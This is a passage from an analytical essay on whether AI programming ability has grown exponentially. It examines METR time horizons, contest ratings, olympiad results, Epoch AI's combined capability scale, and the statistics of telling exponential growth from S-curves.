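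Suppose that doubling the odds takes k times the spending, and that the cost of reaching any fixed score falls 13-fold a year. The odds on a constant budget then double every 12 · ln k / ln 13 months. The two entries for Grok 3 Mini imply a k of about 6, which gives a doubling time of 8 or 9 months. The two for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a k of about 17, which gives 13 months. Both doubling times assume that the 13-fold rate applies to code, which it may not.

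## Has the difficulty of problems solved in one attempt grown exponentially?

A score on a fixed set of problems can't exceed 100%, but problems can always get harder. If models solve half of the problems that take a person ten minutes one year, and half of those that take twenty minutes the next, the length of problem they can handle has doubled. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley that tests AI models, built its best-known measure of progress, the time horizon, on this idea. For one-shot code, this kind of evidence suggests a doubling every few months from 2024 to mid-2025, but it is thin because it relies on solving times that one researcher estimated from practising for job interviews.

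### From human working time to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. In one that takes just under an hour, the person works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writes a Python script to do it. The longest take many hours. Skilled professionals spent more than 2,500 hours in total on timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less affected by a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average is.

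Each AI system then tried every task about eight times. For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes humans, and the fit determines h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

The slope β describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. It averages about 0.6 on METR's tasks, so each doubling in length divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A model with a horizon of one hour would succeed at 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

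The last step is to plot the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date, fit a straight line through the points and calculate the doubling time from its slope.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

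### How fewer errors become longer tasks

The earlier model of a program as a chain of independent steps shows why the horizon has no upper limit. If each step succeeds with probability r, a chain of L steps succeeds half the time when r^L = 1/2, which gives

L = ln(1/2) / ln r.

L, the length of chain that the model completes half the time, is 69 steps at 99% reliability per step, 138 at 99.5%, and 277 at 99.75%. Halving the error rate per step doubles L. So if the error rate halves every year, L doubles every year, even though the error rate can never fall below zero.

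Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested whether every minute of human-equivalent work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. If it does, the logarithm of the success rate should fall in a straight line as problems get longer. Across 22 model configurations, a straight line explained a median of 92% of the variation, but each line had at most six points. Holmes and Schmitt also note that Project Euler problems often depend on one good idea instead of a long chain of steps. The constant-risk formula and METR's logistic curve gave similar time horizons for GPT-5.4, 4.1 and 4.3 hours.

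The exponential trend also depends on measuring difficulty in human time. In the comments on the critical LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee explains that the lengths of METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that models' raw scores on them rise roughly linearly. On such a set of tasks, every few points added to the score multiply the time horizon. Another commenter points out that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%, but Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's.

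People's solving times don't depend on how models perform, so measuring difficulty by them isn't the arbitrary relabelling that can make any rising series exponential. But doubling the human time may not make a task harder for a model by the same amount at every length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a constant increase. They found that difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially.

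### Contest problems of 8, 20 and 40 minutes

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) provides the closest evidence on one-shot code. It applies the time-horizon method to other groups' benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, with problems from November 2024 to May 2025.

METR had no timings of people solving these problems, so Thomas Kwa, who wrote the analysis, estimated them from his own interview preparation, when LeetCode problems had taken him about 8 minutes if easy, 20 if medium and 40 if hard. He assumed the problems in each group ranged from half to twice that time, so the whole set runs from 4 to 80 minutes. METR has little confidence in these times and warns that they may be wrong if newer versions of the benchmark include more of the much harder Codeforces problems.

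For each model, METR estimated the horizon and slope that best matched the model's scores on the easy, medium and hard problems. LiveCodeBench is one of several software, mathematics and science benchmarks on which the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every 2 to 6 months. METR found no clear sign of slower-than-exponential growth on any benchmark it examined, but it considers the result for any single benchmark noisy.

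The LiveCodeBench series also starts with a weak model, Claude 3 Haiku. METR thinks the larger Claude 3 Opus, which was missing from the data, would have done much better. Without it, the trend probably starts too low and looks too steep.

Success fell much faster with length on LiveCodeBench than on METR's own tasks. METR calculated that the slopes would match only if hard problems took about 40 times as long as easy ones, instead of 5 times. This implies a slope of about 1.4 on LiveCodeBench, meaning each doubling in length divides the odds of success by about 4. METR suspects that hard contest problems are harder in ways that don't just make them longer. For example, a short program can depend on an insight that most people would never have.

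The slope affects how fast the horizon appears to grow. METR also tried a cruder method that uses only a model's overall score and assumes a slope of 0.6. This method produced a steeper trend on the same benchmark because it estimated a much longer horizon from o4-mini's high score than the better method did.

The best Vals AI score rose from 49.6% to 83.9% between October 2024 and April 2025, which gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If we assume Kwa's times and equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems, a slope of 1.4 implies that the horizon rose from about 18 minutes to an hour, doubling every three and a half months. A slope of 0.6 implies that it rose from about 18 minutes to almost two and a half hours, doubling every two months.

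Errors in the assumed times can change the trend too. If every problem really takes twice as long as assumed, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. But if hard problems take ten times as long as easy ones, with the times in between stretched to match, the doubling time shrinks by about 30%.

These calculations also can't measure much further improvement. For September 2026, when the best score was 90.5%, the same calculation with a slope of 1.4 gives a horizon of almost 90 minutes, but the longest problems are assumed to take only 80. The formula sets no upper limit on the horizon, but a test without longer problems can't show whether a model could solve three-hour ones. Broken problems would also make the estimate too low.

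Most of the assumed times also fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time hardly predicts difficulty. LiveCodeBench's steep slope shows that its difficulty labels predict difficulty, but not that solving time does, because Kwa assigned the times according to those labels. The LiveCodeBench trend is therefore reasonable evidence that models moved quickly from easy to hard contest problems, but weaker evidence for any particular doubling time.

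### Project Euler and the fastest human solvers

Holmes and Schmitt had actual human times from Project Euler, which records how long after a problem's publication each registered user first submits the right answer. These times include any delay before the user starts the problem, so Holmes and Schmitt took the geometric mean of only the five fastest, whose solvers probably started soon after publication. The study covers 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026.

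Seven models had a longer horizon than every model released before them:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.09 hours |
| o4-mini (high effort) | April 2025 | 0.37 hours |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | August 2025 | 0.56 hours |
| GPT-5.1 (high effort) | November 2025 | 0.68 hours |
| GPT-5.2 (high effort) | December 2025 | 1.82 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.38 hours |
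| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | March 2026 | 4.28 hours |

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these seven values gives a doubling time of about 75 days. Holmes and Schmitt present this as a description of the data and not "a stable law of progress", and the table shows why. The horizon quadrupled in the first few weeks, nearly doubled over about the next seven months, and then grew sixfold in under four months.

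The individual horizons are also uncertain. Only three or four of the 50 problems took the fastest people longer than the top models' horizons, and the 90% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 1.8 to 9.3 hours. Changing the number of human solvers in the comparison shifts the horizons even more. GPT-5.4's horizon is 2.7 hours against the single fastest solver and 107 hours against the fastest 50, many of whom probably started late. The number of solvers can also affect the growth rate, since GPT-5.4's horizon is 1.7 times Gemini 3.1 Pro's with five solvers and 2.4 times with 50.

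The models could run code, so this isn't a one-shot trend. In each attempt, a model could run code up to 200 times before submitting a single number. It didn't learn whether that number was right, but it could test its ideas, fix its bugs and check its formula on small cases. The study is good evidence that models quickly got better at hard computational problems when they could test their work, but it doesn't show how much of that improvement would remain if they couldn't run code.

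### METR's trend for agents

METR's main results are also about agents. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (95% interval: 166 to 240 days), rising from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for o3.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* extended the set to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. By then the original trend also included newer models.

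| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, extended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old estimates for models from before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth seems to have sped up, but the comparison also shows how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes and raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes. Because estimates fell for the old models and rose for the recent ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth.

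By 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

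In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using additional tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

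This trend measures agents that work over many steps with tools, so it doesn't show how fast one-shot coding has improved. Kwa and colleagues credit the agents' progress partly to better tool use and a greater ability to recover from mistakes. In the failed attempts they sampled, GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 cases, and o1 in 2 of 32. Getting out of such loops lengthens an agent's horizon but doesn't help a model that submits a single program.

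The kind of task also changes along the trend. To measure models as weak as GPT-2, Kwa and colleagues needed 66 single-step tasks that take people at most 30 seconds. The early points on the plot therefore come mostly from nearly one-shot answers, while the later ones depend on long agentic tasks. Part of the growth may reflect models learning to use the agentic loop, and a one-shot trend would exclude that part.

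Kwa and colleagues also credit better reasoning and code generation, which should both improve one-shot programs. METR notes that agents often write code in one go where a person would work step by step. But the published horizons don't separate these gains from the effect of feedback. A direct test would give the same models the same timed coding tasks twice, once with the feedback loop and once without it.

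### How much a few tasks matter

*How to game the METR plot* argues that people draw large conclusions from very few tasks. During 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and only 14 of the original tasks were that long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks of two to four hours. There were apparently just six of those, mostly cybersecurity contests. A developer who trained a model on such contests could raise its horizon considerably without making it much better at other software work.

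The post's author also suspected that METR's choice of a logistic curve made an exponential trend almost inevitable. The METR employee replied by fitting quite different curves to each model's results, and the horizons still grew exponentially. The author accepted that the logistic curve probably wasn't the cause. The concern about the choice of tasks is harder to dismiss, and METR shares it.

In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR named the mix of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its time horizon estimates, often a factor of 2 in either direction. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Removing the publicly available tasks usually changed little, but it cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7. METR had also found a mistake in its fitting procedure, and correcting it lowered recent estimates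 by up to 20%.

The note shows how a fitted curve can mislead. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR counted all those failures as successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. Of the 31 tasks in the extended set that take eight hours or more, only 5 had measured times, and METR estimated the rest. Because the times are noisy, the longest are more likely to be overestimates, which would make the strongest models' horizons too long. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

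The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. In January 2026 METR published a post by one of the original paper's main authors, who stands by the long-run slope but doesn't know whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar conclusion in November by including the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong.

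Errors in estimated task length affect the LiveCodeBench trend more than the trend in METR's own tasks. METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, so misjudging some lengths by a factor of 2 barely changes a trend that spans several powers of ten. The longest assumed LiveCodeBench time is only 20 times the shortest, so the same error could change the slope considerably.

### Program length

Program length, like the time a human needs to solve a problem, has no ceiling, and lines of code are much easier to count than human hours. Researchers could group problems by the length of a correct reference solution and find the length at which each model succeeds half the time in one attempt. But no good series of these measurements exists for successive model generations.

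The closest data cover only one point in time. *code_transformed* (2025) measures program length by counting operators, such as a plus sign, and operands, the variables and values they act on. Python programs by Claude averaged 53 operators and operands, compared with 51 for both DeepSeek-V3 and human programmers. These averages don't show the longest program a model can get right.

Length may also be a poor guide to difficulty. Two hundred lines that print a fixed menu are easier to write than ten lines that implement a clever algorithm. METR found similar problems with video length and job price, which also have no upper limit. On one set of questions about videos, GPT-4o did only 10% worse on the longest videos than on the shortest. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't significantly predict whether o1 could do it.

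A long file may also consist of many small, independent problems. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because different people could solve them in parallel. Similarly, a program of a thousand unrelated functions should not count as a thousand times as hard as one function, although all-or-nothing grading would make it much harder to pass. Using length to measure difficulty would require programs whose parts depend on each other, and evidence that models fail more often as those programs get longer.

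## What do contest ratings and combined scales show?

Programming contests measure a problem's difficulty by which people can solve it. Codeforces rates every contestant and, after each contest, every problem. A contestant whose rating equals a problem's rating has a 50% chance of solving it. These ratings aren't capped at 100%, so they can track progress after a test like HumanEval has become too easy. Their drawback is that most published ratings for AI models come from systems that had several tries at each problem.

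### From rating points to odds

The ratings follow the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. For a contestant with rating r and a problem with rating d, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)).

The odds of success are therefore 10^((r − d)/400), so each 400-point rise in the contestant's rating multiplies them by ten. A contestant rated 2,000 has odds of 0.1 on a problem rated 2,400, which is a 9% chance. If the contestant's rating rises to 2,400, the odds become 1, which is a 50% chance. At 2,800, the odds are 10 and the chance is 91%.

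A model doubles its odds of solving a problem when its rating rises by 400 · log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points. If its rating rises by 120 points each year, its odds on every problem double each year, so a straight line on a chart of ratings over time means exponential growth in the odds. Replacing d with another contestant's rating in the same formula gives the chance of finishing ahead of that contestant.

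### Ratings from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) published an early series of ratings. It simulated 12 Codeforces contests held after the models' training data ended and allowed ten submissions per problem. *LiveCodeBench Pro* calculated its ratings from a single attempt per problem, and the models couldn't run code. The later ratings on that benchmark come from Google DeepMind's results page, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, which marks its agentic coding results as single attempts but labels the contest result only "Elo".

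| Model | Date | Rating | Measured by | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 808 | OpenAI | 10 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1,258 | Same | 10 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 1,673 | Same | 10 |
| o3, early version | By February 2025 | 2,724 | Same | 10, chosen from 1,162 programs |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 592 | *LiveCodeBench Pro* | 1 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 1,777 | Same | 1 |
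| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 1,992 | Same | 1 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | April 2025 | 2,116 | Same | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2,439 | Google DeepMind | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 2,887 | Same | Not stated |

In OpenAI's series, the rating rises by 1,916 points from GPT-4o to o3, which would mean that the odds of solving any given problem grew about 60,000-fold. But o3 could run code while it reasoned. It also wrote 1,162 programs per problem, and a scoring function picked the ten most promising to submit. On one problem rated 2,300, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, yet o3 got credit for solving it with no failed submissions. It solved 73 of the 102 problems in OpenAI's results (72%), while a single program had, on average, only a 45% chance of passing.

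In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, o4-mini's rating at medium effort rose from 1,793 with one attempt to 2,334 with ten, which multiplies the odds of solving a given problem by more than 20. OpenAI had reported 2,719 for o4-mini with several attempts and access to a terminal. *LiveCodeBench Pro* attributes most of the remaining gap of about 400 points to the terminal, which lets the model compile its program, run the examples and check its answers against a slow but simple solution.

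If Google's ratings also come from single attempts, the best one-shot rating rose by 1,110 points from o3-mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the odds doubled about every six weeks for a year. The rise was uneven, at about 135 points a month until April 2025, 45 a month until November and almost 150 a month after that. Google's figure for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was 2,393, slightly below Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI.

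Some of this unevenness may come from the choice of contests. In early 2025, o4-mini at high effort was rated above 2,300 on some contests but around 1,900 on later ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating fell by nearly 600 points to about 1,400. Human contestants seldom lose that many points in a few rounds. *LiveCodeBench Pro* suggests that contest organisers may have started to pick problems that are hard for AI models, to discourage cheating. A shift of 400 to 600 points equals five to seven months of progress at the average pace of the series.

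### Easy, medium and hard contest problems

By April 2025, LiveCodeBench Pro had 584 problems from Codeforces, university contests and olympiads for school students. Medallists from international programming olympiads labelled each problem by the skills it needs. Problems rated up to 2,000 count as easy, those above 3,000 as hard, and those in between as medium. In mid-2025, with one attempt per problem and no tools, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

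| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% |

Most of the gain from GPT-4o to o3-mini was on easy problems, and most of the gain from o3-mini to o4-mini was on medium ones. The models may have made progress towards solving the hard problems even though they scored zero on them. At a rating of 2,116, the Elo formula predicts only a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3,000, so a model's chance could increase several times over and it could still solve none. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of 2,887, the formula predicts a 34% chance, or 3% for a problem rated 3,500, but these are not measured scores.

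The prediction also assumes that the same problems are hard for models and people, which is only partly true. In OpenAI's data, 59% of o3's programs solved one problem rated 2,900, but only one in 1,162 solved another rated 2,000. The medallists found that models did well on problems that need standard techniques or a long derivation, and badly on those that depend on noticing one unexpected fact. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), the AI solver beat the average contestant by 29 points out of 100 on one of three olympiad tasks, but scored below average on the other two.

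The medallists also compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model's programs had 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm than the people's did, and 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. The model's programs also failed the examples printed in the problem in 45 more cases. A person would normally run those examples before submitting, but a model working in one shot can't.

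The clearest recent one-shot results come from *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), in which Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues at Nvidia tested several open models in the same harness. They measured the share of LiveCodeBench Pro problems each model solved with one generated program, averaged over eight runs. GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025) scored 66.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) scored 78.2%, and GLM-5.2 (June 2026) scored 83.8%. The paper doesn't split these scores by difficulty, so we don't know how many hard problems each model solved.

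From GPT-OSS-120B to GLM-5.2, the odds doubled in about seven and a half months, far longer than the six weeks that the Elo ratings suggest. One reason is that the open models were not the best available. Another is that averaging over problems of very different difficulty dampens the growth. A 120-point rise in rating doubles the odds of solving each problem, but it barely changes the success rate on problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, so those problems add little to the rise in the overall score.

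### The contests of 2026

The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring some of the world's best competitive programmers to Japan each year. The finals have a heuristic division, where contestants aim for the best possible score on an open-ended task, and an algorithm division, where each problem has an exact answer. In 2025 OpenAI entered only the heuristic division, and its model came second. According to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*, the human winner's score was about 9.5% higher.

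In July 2026, OpenAI's system won both divisions of the AtCoder contest. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that it solved all five algorithm problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. It scored 8,300 points, and the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

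The system did not solve every problem on its first attempt. Two hours into the contest, it had failed several times on the two hardest problems, and it needed about another hour to solve the first of them. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness to increase the computation it used during the contest. He added that OpenAI couldn't have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

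Nvidia's result on the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, is much better documented. Its system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 problems, while the best human contestant scored 498.27 and a gold medal required 361.12. Ficek and colleagues ran it during the contest, before the problems were public, with the same time limits and ban on internet access as the contestants. The run was unofficial and the organisers didn't supervise it.

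For each problem, the system worked in five rounds:

1. The model wrote 200 candidate programs, or 1,000 in the last round.
2. Software selected ten of them and submitted them.
3. The contest's judge returned a score for each part of the problem.
4. The model used those scores and some of its earlier programs to write the next round of candidates.

For each problem, the system can generate up to 1,800 programs and make up to 50 submissions, using as many as 760 graphics processors. Human contestants are also allowed 50 submissions per problem, but they can't write that many programs in five hours.

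The same model is far weaker in one shot. On the 2025 problems, which the team used for development, the version that ran in the contest would have scored about 317 points with a single program per problem, below the 438.3 required for gold that year. An earlier version scored 304 points with one program per problem and 502 after five rounds, so choosing among candidates and learning from the judge's scores added almost 200 points. Luck also affected the scores, which ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 when Ficek and colleagues repeated the 2026 contest five times with their standard method. The lowest was just below the best human's score.

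OpenAI's system scored 213 points at the 2024 IOI, around the middle of the field. A year later, a newer one ranked ahead of all but five of the 330 contestants. The rise from there to Nvidia's 2026 result looks very fast, but these scores depend heavily on the number of attempts. OpenAI's 2024 score rose from 213 to 362 when the system was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50. Yang and colleagues report that their small Nvidia model, which reached gold on the 2025 problems, scored 439 points within 2,000 generated programs and 508 within 5,000.

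### Ratings above the best humans

The best people on Codeforces have ratings of around 3,500, so there is little to measure higher ratings against. If a model solves every problem in a contest, the results set only a lower limit on its rating, because a rating of 4,000 would make them likely and any higher rating would make them even more likely. *LiveCodeBench Pro* avoids an infinite rating by assuming in advance that ratings follow a bell curve, but the rating of a model that solves everything then depends mostly on that assumption.

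Problem ratings have the same weakness because they come from human results. If nobody solves a problem, the contest shows that it is hard but not how hard. OpenAI's five out of five at AtCoder therefore puts its system above the finalists but doesn't show by how much. A system that solves all five again next year could be slightly better or vastly better. Contests between models could still rank them, but the ratings would no longer compare models with people.

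### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, found a way to follow progress past the ceiling of any one test. Their "Rosetta Stone" method joins many benchmarks into a single scale with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, C a model's capability and D a benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is larger when a benchmark's problems are all of similar difficulty. When C equals D, the score is 50%.

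On the combined scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a benchmark with D = 2 and α = 3, the formula predicts scores of 33% for GPT-4o and 88% for GPT-5. In practice, the scores are known, and the capabilities and difficulties are estimated from them. An old model and a new one can be compared even if they were never given the same test, because some models released between them have scores on both the old tests and the new ones.

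The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They fitted C, D and α by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The fit did not use the models' dates. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense in language, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

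The capability of the best models, plotted by release date, rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A line with a bend also fitted the data, rising by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 after that. The evidence for the bend is modest, because the method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that had none.

### What a straight line means

A straight line on this scale means that the odds of success grow exponentially on every benchmark that fits the formula. At 0.55 units a year, the odds double every 15 months on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and every 5 months on one with a slope of 3. The line doesn't mean that capability itself doubles, because the scale has no natural zero.

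The conversion to time horizons is a separate step with its own data. Ho and colleagues compared their capability values with METR's horizons and found that

horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58),

which accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. By this formula, 0.55 units a year double the horizon about every four months. Since METR measured its horizons with agents, this exponential says little about programs written in one attempt.

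A straight line on the combined scale is still better evidence than a straight line through the log-odds of one test. It is easy to stretch a single benchmark's scale to straighten a curve, but stretching a scale built from 38 overlapping benchmarks would make it fit the individual benchmarks less well. The fit is far from perfect, though, as the formula explains an average of 71% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 25 scores. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is especially hard to estimate because almost every model scores near zero on them.

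### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same method to new results and publishes the scores, on a different numerical scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, no later model has led for four months. In the mid-2026 version of the index, o3 had 147 points, GPT-5 had 150, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, had 161. In November, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra.

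The best score therefore rose by 14 points in the year to April 2026 and by 13 in the next six and a half months. Gains appear to have accelerated, but the individual scores are uncertain. The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158 to 170, and those 12 points equal almost a year of progress at the earlier pace.

The index is a poor substitute for a one-shot coding test because it combines mathematics, science, general knowledge and agentic work, and models differ in what they do best. Ho and colleagues found that their formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified, an agentic coding test, and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's. The index ranks Claude Opus 4.1 above GPT-OSS-120B, by 144 to 141, but in Vals AI's runs of LiveCodeBench, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 66.5% and GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.2%.

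Epoch AI also lists one value per model, regardless of how long the model reasons. Claude Opus 4.5 has 149.6 points with its thinking mode on or off, although turning it on raised its LiveCodeBench score by almost 9 points. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the index rose by almost 9 points while the score on the saturated LiveCodeBench stayed at about 85%. It's unclear from the index how much of that rise came from better programming. The single-program scores from Nvidia's harness are more direct evidence that one-shot coding kept improving, because they come from harder problems and kept rising into June 2026.

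## Can the data tell an exponential from an S-curve?

HumanEval scores can fit both descriptions, because an S-curve in the score can be exponential growth in the odds of a correct answer. Time horizons have no built-in ceiling, so for them the two curves give different forecasts. An S-curve that three researchers fitted to METR's horizons in February 2026 levelled off at about three and a half hours, but a model released that month had a horizon of about 12 hours. It is much harder to tell from the data whether the exponential growth rate is steady or rising.

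### The candidate curves

What sets these curves apart is their proportional growth rate, the percentage by which a quantity grows per unit of time.

| Curve | Formula | Proportional growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Falls as y rises |
| Exponential | y = a · e^(rt) | Constant at r |
| Logistic | y = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) | r(1 − y/L), which falls to zero at the ceiling L |
| Gompertz | y = L · e^(−e^(−r(t − t₀))) | r · ln(L/y), which also falls to zero at L |
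| Hyperbolic | y = a / (T − t) | 1/(T − t), which grows without limit as the date T approaches |

The logistic and Gompertz curves are both S-shaped, or sigmoid. Each steepens until its inflection point at t₀, then flattens. The logistic curve reaches this point at half its ceiling and the Gompertz curve at 37% of it, so the Gompertz curve flattens more gradually. The hyperbolic curve is one of several that grow faster than exponentially. Each of its doublings takes half as long as the one before, and it reaches infinity on date T.

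A logistic curve is almost the same as an exponential when it is far below its ceiling. The curves in this table all start at 1 and initially double about once a year.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
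| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After four years, the two logistic curves differ by only 13%, although one ceiling is ten times the other. If each measurement could be off by a factor of two, as METR's often can, nobody could estimate the ceiling from those four years of data. A logistic curve drops to half the matching exponential only when it reaches about half its ceiling, so with errors that large, a slowdown becomes clear only around the inflection point.

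### Ten points from HumanEval

A curve with more parameters can bend closer to the data even if it describes them no better. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this by charging for each parameter. For a least-squares fit to n points, it is

AIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + 2k,

apart from a constant that is the same for every curve. RSS is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better, and a curve whose AIC is Δ above the best has a relative likelihood of e^(−Δ/2).

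Krakauer used AIC to compare a Gompertz curve, a logistic curve and a straight line on HumanEval. He fitted them to the ten data points of what he calls the "frontier envelope", the highest score that any model had reached by each date. His Gompertz and logistic curves have four parameters each, and the straight line has two.

With only ten points, the usual penalty is too small. A corrected version, AICc, adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), which is 8 for k = 4 and 1.7 for k = 2. Many statisticians also count the size of the random error as a parameter, which raises k to 5 and 3 and the corrections to 15 and 4.

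| Curve | AIC | Relative likelihood | AICc with k = 4 or 2 | AICc with k = 5 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | 34.7 | 1 | 42.7 | 49.7 |
| Logistic | 35.8 | 0.58 | 43.8 | 50.8 |
| Straight line | 37.0 | 0.32 | 38.7 | 41.0 |

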